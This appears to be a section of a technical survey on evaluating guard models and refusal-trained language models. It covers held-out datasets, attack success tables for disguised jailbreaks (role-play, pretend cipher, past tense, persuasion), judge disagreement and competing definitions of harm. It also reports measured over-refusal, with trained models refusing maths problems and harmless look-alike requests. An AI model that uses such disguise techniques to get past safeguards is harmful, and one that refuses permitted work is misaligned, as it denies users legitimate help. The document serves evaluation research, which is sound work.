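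Training and evaluation data overlap most when both come from one merged collection. Machlovi and colleagues designed GuardEval for both uses and fine-tuned their guard, GGuard, on data drawn from it. GGuard's macro F1 on GuardEval's prompts is 0.83, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Only GGuard was trained on GuardEval's labels, so much of its lead may disappear on datasets outside the collection. Machlovi and colleagues also tested on outside datasets, and those results allow a fairer comparison.

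A developer who wants to train on pooled datasets should set aside two or three whole datasets before choosing the mix. These should have different origins and, if possible, different policies. The developer should not use them for any decision about the mix, including how much synthetic data to add and which sources to drop. If the developer later adds one of them to the training data, another dataset should be held out in its place.

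## Testing refusal-trained models on other red-team datasets

Unlike a safety classifier, a refusal-trained model doesn't score requests, so testers have no threshold to adjust when it does badly on a new dataset. Changing how readily it refuses takes a new system prompt or more training. The dataset's builders define harm when they choose which requests to include, and the tester does so again when choosing a judge. The attack success rate can therefore rise on a new dataset because the model gives more harmful help, the dataset includes requests that the training data treated as acceptable, or the judge is stricter.

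### The test procedure

1. Fine-tune the model on one red-team dataset and hold back some of its requests. Fine-tune a control copy on harmless requests only, because any fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses.
2. Give the original model, the control and the trained model the held-back requests, then several red-team datasets with different origins.
3. Add ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Look-alikes used in training can't also measure excess refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains on 250 XSTest prompts, which rules those prompts out as a test.
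4. Sample several answers to each request and save them all.
5. Score the saved answers with at least two judges, and have people label a sample that includes answers on which the judges agree.

The tester also has to say how they combined the samples. If a request gets a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* answers is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that all of them are is *p*^*N*. With *p* = 10% and eight samples, these chances are 57% and practically zero. The 57% figure is most relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

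A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. The attack looked strongest in one comparison, but had the lowest success rate after a correction for false positives.

### Refusal training on PKU-SafeRLHF

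In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat or safety training. The training data paired harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF (called SafeRLHF in earlier sections) with refusals from GPT-4o, and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The smaller training set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000.

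The plain test requests came from Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. The other four sets disguise harmful requests with role-play, a pretend cipher, past-tense wording or persuasive arguments. Llama Guard 3 judged all the answers. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Test set | Smaller training set | Larger training set | Larger set, 8 samples | Larger set, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
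| Plain requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Role-play | 31.5 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| Pretend cipher | 50.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

Refusal training transferred well to plain requests from other datasets, which Wang and colleagues treat as familiar, but badly to disguised ones. Even a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B trained on the larger set, complied with 94.5% of the requests using the cipher, compared with 1.5% of the plain ones.

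More training data helped against past-tense requests but not against role-play. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the larger set (14% of examples, compared with 24%), which may have made the model more willing to answer. The persuasion rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used only 50 requests, so the rise from 84% to 92% could be chance.

The rates fall as the number of samples grows, so an attack apparently counts as successful only if every sampled answer is harmful. If each role-play request had the same 45.5% chance of success, only about 0.2% would succeed all eight times. The actual figure is 20.5%, so the model must answer some requests harmfully nearly every time and others only occasionally.

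Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge to refuse these attacks but that refusal training doesn't reliably make the model use it. The results show that the model can answer many of the disguised requests safely. But a user normally sees one answer, so an operator would get the lower rates only by generating many answers and having a guard model pick a safe one.

Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains the model to reason about a request, rate the safety of its reasoning and then answer. With the larger training set and a single answer per request, the 8B model's attack success rates were 0% on plain requests, 4% on role-play, 0% on the cipher, 17% on past tense and 44% on persuasion. Llama Guard 3, which judged the answers, also filtered the training examples, so the model may have learned the judge's mistakes. The main helpfulness tests cover coding,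 mathematics and tool use, so they don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Meta's own safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 2% of the role-play requests, none of the cipher ones, 21% of the past-tense ones and 32% of the persuasive ones. Broader safety training can evidently prevent much of the compliance with these kinds of requests, though Meta may have trained on some of the same public attacks.

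### Low attack success through excess refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that someone had previously modified to stop refusing. They used one set of harmful requests with refusals, plus harmless examples from Alpaca. The test sets include SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe request, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems. The table gives percentages:

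| Training | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Refused, GSM8K | Refused, JailbreakBench harmless | Refused, OR-Bench hard look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 84.6 | 0 | 10 | 16.8 |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 1.4 | 0 | 95.8 | 96 | 99.9 |
| Refusals and matched harmless requests | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 56 | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 67 | 98.5 |

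Training with Alpaca transferred almost perfectly when measured only by attack success, but the model had learned to refuse nearly everything, including maths problems. The judge checked only for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a model that answered every prompt with one of these phrases would get a perfect safety score.

The model trained with reinforcement learning refused none of the maths problems but 98.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful. A tester using only ordinary harmless requests would have missed this over-refusal, so the harmless test set needs prompts like those in OR-Bench too.

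Xue and colleagues traced the refusals to harmless parts of the training requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request. After training with Alpaca, the model refused 71% of these cleaned-up requests, and 45% of versions reworded to be much less similar. They then trained on 248 harmless examples made from the cleaned-up requests instead of about 22,000 from Alpaca. The third row of the table shows the resulting model, which refuses far less often but still more often than the original model on every harmless set.

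In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, got a harmful answer. They trained on the half of those prompts that succeeded most often, paired with the model's own safe answers. Here are the results in per cent:

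| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Attack success, ClearHarm | Refused, WildGuardMix look-alikes | Refused, plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Harmless requests only | 12.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
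| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 7.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Training on jailbreaks alone lowered attack success on all three sets, but the model refused 80% of the look-alikes. Mixing look-alikes into the training reduced these refusals but also removed most of the transfer. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell by more than half when the mixed models were trained on the hardest jailbreaks, but by less than a third when they were trained on random ones. On WildGuardMix, it fell only from 3.2% to 2.9% with the hardest jailbreaks and rose to 4.4% with random ones. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stay well below the original on all three safety sets, but the WildGuardMix figures contradict this.

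Fine-tuning on harmless requests alone raised attack success on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, from 1.1% to 6.8%, which shows why the control is useful. WildGuardMix is a weak test of transfer because many of its disguised prompts were made with the same method as WildJailbreak's.

The same three guard models chose the safe training answers and judged the test answers by majority vote. If two of them label the same kind of harmful answer as safe, the refusal-trained model can learn to give it, and the test will count it as safe.

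### One set of answers, two judges

Qwen used Qwen3Guard to train the chat model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. One version of the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Controversial content counted as unsafe, as in the guard's strict mode. A hybrid reward instead used a helpfulness score and penalised both unsafe answers and refusals.

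The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, and so did the 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless test prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't test transfer to another dataset, but it does show how much the judge matters. Qwen avoided using Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored the answers with Qwen3-235B, a large general model, and WildGuard. These are the results without the model's reasoning mode:

| Model | Safe by Qwen3-235B | Safe by WildGuard | Refusals |
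|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Trained with the guard alone | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Trained with the hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The two judges' scores for the original model differ by 17.2 points, so they must disagree on at least 17.2% of its answers. They agree almost completely on the guard-only model because refusals are easy to judge. Qwen doesn't report the refusal rate by prompt type. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model answered about 75 of them, so it refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

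The judges' disagreement matters most for the hybrid model, the one somebody might want to deploy. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 35.3% to 1.9% with WildGuard as the judge, a 95% reduction. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the rate fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a 74% reduction that leaves it about seven times as high as the final rate under WildGuard.

Neither judge is fully independent. Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, and many of WildGuard's training prompts share an origin with WildJailbreak. Human labels for a few hundred of the disputed answers would show which judge is more accurate.

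Published attack success rates for the same model can also differ a good deal between papers. Gupta and colleagues report 20.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on WildJailbreak's test prompts before any further training, while *Command-V* (2025) reports 31.3% on what appear to be the same prompts. Different judges, system prompts or answer lengths could explain the difference, so neither figure is a safe baseline for other experiments.

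### Why judges disagree

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used eight judges to score the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models to disguised versions of AdvBench's harmful requests. The first author labelled every answer and counted 48 (4.6%) as harmful help. Across the eight judges, the two models' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

OpenAI's moderation tool looked accurate overall, with a rate of 5.6%. But it flagged 58 answers, of which only 13 were among the 48. The study gives enough detail to sort most of its 80 errors:

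- It missed 35 harmful answers, 23 of them to requests for misinformation, which its policy doesn't cover. Those 23 are a difference in scope.
- It wrongly flagged 45 answers. At least 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Those are plain mistakes.
- The other 25 errors could be either.

The HarmBench judge missed 21 harmful answers for a different reason. It counts an answer as harmful only if it is an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, and 14 of the 21 responded to requests for things like fake news or fake reviews.

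Judges can also apply different standards to partial help. The judge prompt in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) counts any discussion of the request without a firm refusal as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obviously absurd story did not count. The cut-off score can matter as much as the prompt's wording. When one of their judges rated answers from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as harmful but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

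The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that had a lower success rate on Claude Haiku (24%) than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%) under a rule-based judge, but a higher one on Haiku (64% versus 36%) under a ChatGPT judge. Large differences are less likely to be reversed. Under all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, disabling the models' refusal mechanism had a success rate 58 to 91 points higher than disguising the requests.

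Fine-tuning can also damage a model so that it produces nonsense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent answers that a safety judge can't reliably label. A test should count these answers separately, because the model has neither refused nor helped.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge, were only slightly better than chance at matching human labels. The answers were unusually hard to judge, because people labelled only those that another judge had already flagged, and the accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Judges would do much better on a normal mixture, which contains many obvious refusals.

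The same study corrects attack success by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but ignores the harmful answers that the judge missed. In Wan and colleagues' data, the correction would lower the moderation tool's estimate from 5.6% to 1.3%, much further from the 4.6% found by human labeling. Also dividing by the judge's recall (13 out of 48) gives 4.6%, but estimating recall requires human labels for some of the answers that the judge did not flag.

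### Splitting the loss

The three-score method for guard models also works here, with saved answers in place of verdicts. Suppose a trained model has an attack success rate of 4% on held-back source requests, confirmed by people, and the usual judge gives 24% on 200 requests from another dataset. People then read all 200 answers under the source policy, with these invented results:

| Finding | Answers | Share of 200 |
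|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and harmful help | 26 | 13% |
| Flagged, but only the target policy forbids it | 12 | 6% |
| Flagged, but a refusal or nonsense | 10 | 5% |
| Passed, but harmful help | 6 | 3% |
| Passed, and not harmful help | 146 | 73% |

The true rate of harmful help is 16%. Of the 20-point rise, 12 points come from harmful help, 6 from a difference in scope, and 2 from judge errors (5 points of false alarms minus 3 points of misses).

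None of the training studies above reports such a split, but the PKU-SafeRLHF results allow a rough estimate. Llama Guard 3 scored every test set, so the rise from 3.5% on plain requests to between 45.5% and 92% on disguised ones can't come from switching judges. It may make more mistakes on disguised requests, but even if half of the answers it flagged were harmless, 23% to 46% of answers would still be harmful, so most of the rise probably comes from harmful help. Past-tense requests are the least certain case, because some policies allow questions about how people did something in the past.

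For smaller differences, such as 2.9% versus 3.2% on WildGuardMix, the choice of judge could easily decide the result, so testers need human labels. They can save effort by first labeling the answers on which the judges disagree. In Wan and colleagues' data, these 112 of the 1,040 answers included 39 of the 48 cases of harmful help. Testers still need to label a random sample of the rest, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges nearly always agreed but were consistently wrong.

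## Whether one standard of harm exists to test against

Human labels can show which judge or guard model is wrong only if people agree on what "harmful" means. There are three views on this. On the core view, people everywhere agree that certain things are harmful, so a benchmark can use those to score any classifier. On the relative view, "harmful" means nothing apart from a harm policy, so accuracy on someone else's dataset, without a stated policy, only measures agreement with the people who labeled it. On the pair view, a classifier should receive a policy with each item, and its score should measure how well it applied that policy.

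### Evidence for a core

Guard models agree best on blunt requests. In Qwen's comparison, most guards had an F1 of 97 to 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, but between 51 and 83 on ToxicChat. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench is harmful, though, so F1 there reflects only recall. Converting Qwen's F1 scores with recall = F1 / (2 − F1) gives the recall figures below:

| Guard model | Recall, SimpleSafetyTests | Recall, HarmBench | F1, ToxicChat |
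|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99% | 98% | 53.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 99% | 98% | 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 95% | 97% | 82.8 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 97% | 60% | 75.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 72% | 43% | 69.4 |

The high scores show that these guards catch blatant cases, but not that they can tell a blatant case from a harmless prompt on the same subject. The lower F1 on ToxicChat doesn't show that agreement about harm is limited to blatant cases, because harmful prompts are rare in ToxicChat, and that alone would lower F1.

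A fairer test of the core would pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. Scale AI's *Fortress* does this for more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, which draw on US and international law. It scores risky answers and needless refusals separately, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything.

People's ratings also give some support for a core. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). A language model had written the prompts to cover 11 levels of harm. Raters disagreed most about the middle and upper-middle levels, and prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings. But the researchers wanted borderline prompts, so they aimed to take only 3% of the set, four or five prompts, from the top two levels.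 They also gave raters a question about trafficking children as the example of a 100, so the study couldn't test whether people agreed on that rating.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed another dataset, in which about 1,400 people in eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Vietnam, rated 66 harmful topics. When any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe, all 66 topics were unsafe. The countries agreed, but only about topics that researchers had already picked as harmful. People who agree that terrorism is harmful may still disagree about a particular question on explosives.

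### Child sexual abuse material and the law

Law offers the strongest case for a shared core of harm. More than 170 states have ratified a United Nations protocol from 2000 that requires them to criminalise the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material. Safety standards also treat child sexual abuse differently from other crimes. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark's rules allow a chatbot to describe a murder or a robbery, but not the sexual abuse of anyone under 18.

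Even laws against child sexual abuse material differ between countries. Japan outlawed possession only in 2014 and left drawn images out of the ban. These laws also mainly concern images, while a text classifier mostly receives questions. A parent who asks how abusers approach children online mentions the crime but does nothing wrong, and AILuminate allows a chatbot to give information about such crimes. Near-universal laws therefore show that a category belongs in the core, but they don't show which prompts belong there.

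More exactly, an item belongs to the core if every policy on a given list that addresses it forbids it. Adding a policy to the list can shrink the core but never enlarge it, so "universal harm" depends on which policies the builder consulted. HarmBench's builders worked from a summary of four companies' policies. For *Adversarial Robustness*, Scale AI chose 1,000 prompts by a "principle of universal harm", meaning harms that most model providers would agree to guard against. It still had to write its own definitions, and it conceded that companies' definitions are likely to differ.

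The definition doesn't count an item as permitted just because a policy omits it. Otherwise, instructions for running a scam would drop out of the core because ShieldGemma's four categories don't mention fraud. That omission probably explains part of ShieldGemma's low recall in the table, and Google's developers may well agree that the missed prompts are harmful.

### Disagreement that more annotation can't remove

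The relative view is right about a good deal of ordinary safety data, but not every disagreement between annotators supports it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements about BeaverTails items into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. An annotator who judges the prompt when the task is to judge the response has made an operational failure, which better training would fix. A policy that doesn't explain how to treat a hypothetical scenario is ambiguous and can be clarified. But if two people disagree about whether information on sexual behaviour is harmful at all, clarifying the policy only writes one person's view into it.

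A majority vote hides why annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied how annotators separate hateful from offensive posts in the dataset HateXplain, and argues that averaging their labels presents a value judgement as a fact. It suggests that safety classifiers trained on such labels become overconfident on disputed items, but calls this a hypothesis because its evidence comes from one dataset. With only three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could also mean that one of them misread the post.

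Larger groups of raters allow a better test. Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and their countries. In six of them, knowing a rater's cultural zone improved predictions of their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. The improvement was usually small. Knowing the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 1% to 19%, so most of the differences are between individuals.

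They then divided countries into four groups by two measures from the World Values Survey: how traditional or secular people's values are, and how much those values emphasize survival or self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if it was likely that a majority in only one group would call it unsafe. In four of the datasets, 11% to 14% of items met this test. One was a comment condemning the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

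The paper's headline 10% figure is less reliable than its modelling. The rule behind the figure accepts groups of as few as three raters. If a third of the people in each of two groups would call an item unsafe, the groups don't differ, yet with three raters from each, the rule would still flag the item about 19% of the time. Groups were often larger, which lowers the risk, and a stricter cut-off reduced the share of sensitive items to about 3%. The rule also misses items that split the groups two against two. The paper's conclusion calls the 10% a share of unsafe items, but it is a share of all items with ratings from at least two groups.

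Some local differences are in facts rather than values. AIM Intelligence (2026), a safety company, announced XL-SafetyBench, which has 5,500 test cases based on the laws and customs of ten countries. One example in its press release is fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system of lump-sum lease deposits. Fraud is a crime everywhere, so a model that misses this case lacks knowledge of Korean housing rather than a Korean definition of harm.

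Defining harm relative to a policy doesn't settle every item, because annotators who share a policy still disagree about what it means. And if "harmful" means only that something violates a policy, it makes no sense to call a policy too lax, yet people often do and often agree.

### AILuminate as a shared standard

One reply to the relative view is that everyone could agree on a policy and test against it. AILuminate does this for general-purpose chatbots. Its 12 hazard categories include violent crimes, privacy, defamation and hate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical hazards as a "minimum of safety" that stricter providers may exceed. Sexual content and specialised advice are contextual hazards, which a tester can switch off when they don't apply to a product. Annotators must judge by the written policy rather than their own beliefs.

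The test has a practice set and a secret official set, each with 12,000 prompts. Several language models together decide whether each answer violates the policy. A chatbot is "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers violate it. The other grades depend on a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best small open-weight models. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Fair" means up to 3 times as many.

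Suppose 1.9% of a chatbot's answers violate the policy and the reference score is 2%, so the chatbot is graded "Good". If better open models later lower the reference to 1%, the chatbot's grade drops to "Fair" even though its answers haven't changed.

This system makes results comparable, but it doesn't make them correct. The automatic judge was tuned to miss few violations, so it flags many harmless answers. It also raises these false alarms on the reference models, which makes the grades more reliable than the raw percentages. MLCommons keeps the judge's design secret so that developers can't use it as a filter, but this also prevents outsiders from examining its errors. All the prompts try to elicit hazardous answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would be graded "Excellent".

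The policy also reflects choices about what counts as harm. For medical, legal, financial or electoral advice, annotators check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so dangerously wrong medical advice can pass if it tells the user to see a doctor. Insults about someone's profession or political affiliation don't count as hate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard follows US cultural norms and had no public comment period.

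MLCommons reports that two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a risk label for buyers and managers, described as a "consistent, comparable indicator of model safety", and a framework for region- and industry-specific benchmarks. These aims conflict, because if the French and Indian versions apply different rules, the same label will mean different things in the two countries.

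### GuardSet-X and rules from real documents

The opposite reply is to test against many policies that organisations already use. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and government regulation. A software agent gathered the documents, and GPT-4o helped turn them into over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break a given rule, and these were rewritten into harmless texts on the same subject. Each label therefore comes from the rule the model was told to break or follow.

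These are F1 scores for four of the 19 guards tested. Since each unsafe text has a harmless counterpart, the last row assumes that half the items are unsafe.

| Guard model or service | Social media messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 83.5 |
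| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

No guard scored higher than Granite Guardian on the EU AI Act, and its score is barely above that of a program that flags everything. Most guards' policies don't cover this law, so low recall is unsurprising. But scope doesn't fully explain Llama Guard 4's result. Its F1 of 5.3 and recall of 3.8% imply that only about 9% of the items it flagged were labeled unsafe, compared with about half if it had flagged items at random. Averaging over categories could distort this figure, but it is low enough to justify checking those labels by hand.

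GuardSet-X takes its rules from real documents, which gives authority to the rules but not to the labels. The EU AI Act mostly regulates people who build and deploy AI systems, so deciding that a chat message violates it takes interpretation, and a language model did much of the interpreting. Kang and colleagues also merged similar rules from different organisations, so two platforms with different limits on nudity, for example, could end up sharing one rule that neither wrote. GuardSet-X is much closer to real policies than a taxonomy invented for a benchmark, but its builders still made many of the decisions about what counts as a violation.

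### Scoring the policy and the item together

*Shieldstral* argues that no single taxonomy fits every product, because text that suits a cybersecurity research tool could be harmful on a mental health platform. Its classifier answers a yes-or-no question about a text. Each test question comes with one text that should get "yes" and a closely related text that should get "no". For example, if the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, the answer for a text about a kidnapping should be "no", although the text is unsafe. Even an accurate detector of general harm fails such items because it doesn't distinguish between types of harm.

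The model scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with about 67% for always answering "yes". This is good evidence that it uses the question, but weaker evidence that it could follow a full policy. The questions are one sentence long and mostly about a text's topic, while real policies contain exceptions. For example, AILuminate's rules allow a bank robber in a story to urge an accomplice to go through with the robbery, but don't allow the chatbot to urge the user to do so. The team that built the classifier also built the test, using texts written by language models.

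Most guards currently follow unfamiliar policies poorly, which is a reason to test for this skill rather than an objection to the pair view. The harder objection is that the score doesn't measure whether the policy is good. A classifier that faithfully applied a policy permitting child sexual abuse material would get a perfect score.

### What each view asks of a benchmark author

An author who holds the core view should publish the list of policies behind the core and remove any item that one of them permits. They should also pair every harmful item with a similar harmless one, and report both recall and the false positive rate. Most current guards would probably score near the top on recall, so the benchmark could set a minimum requirement but couldn't rank good guards.

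On the relative view, the annotation guidelines matter as much as the data. The author should publish them in full, with every annotator's vote and some information about the annotators' backgrounds, and should describe the score as agreement with those guidelines. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by cultural group as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. They also found that language models couldn't reliably predict how each group would vote, so simulated raters are a poor way to save money.

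The pair view takes the most work, because the author has to supply several complete policies and find items on which they disagree. The classifier judges each item under both policies, as in the stricter control test for policy prompts. At least one policy should be newly written, so that no classifier can have trained on it, and people should check the labels against the policy text, since a model may misread a rule. The author can meet the objection about bad policies by adding a small core set, along with similar harmless items, that the classifier must get right whichever policy is in the prompt. The core set needs to contain only items that every policy in the benchmark already forbids. This combination is the most useful of the designs for a guard that will serve several products.
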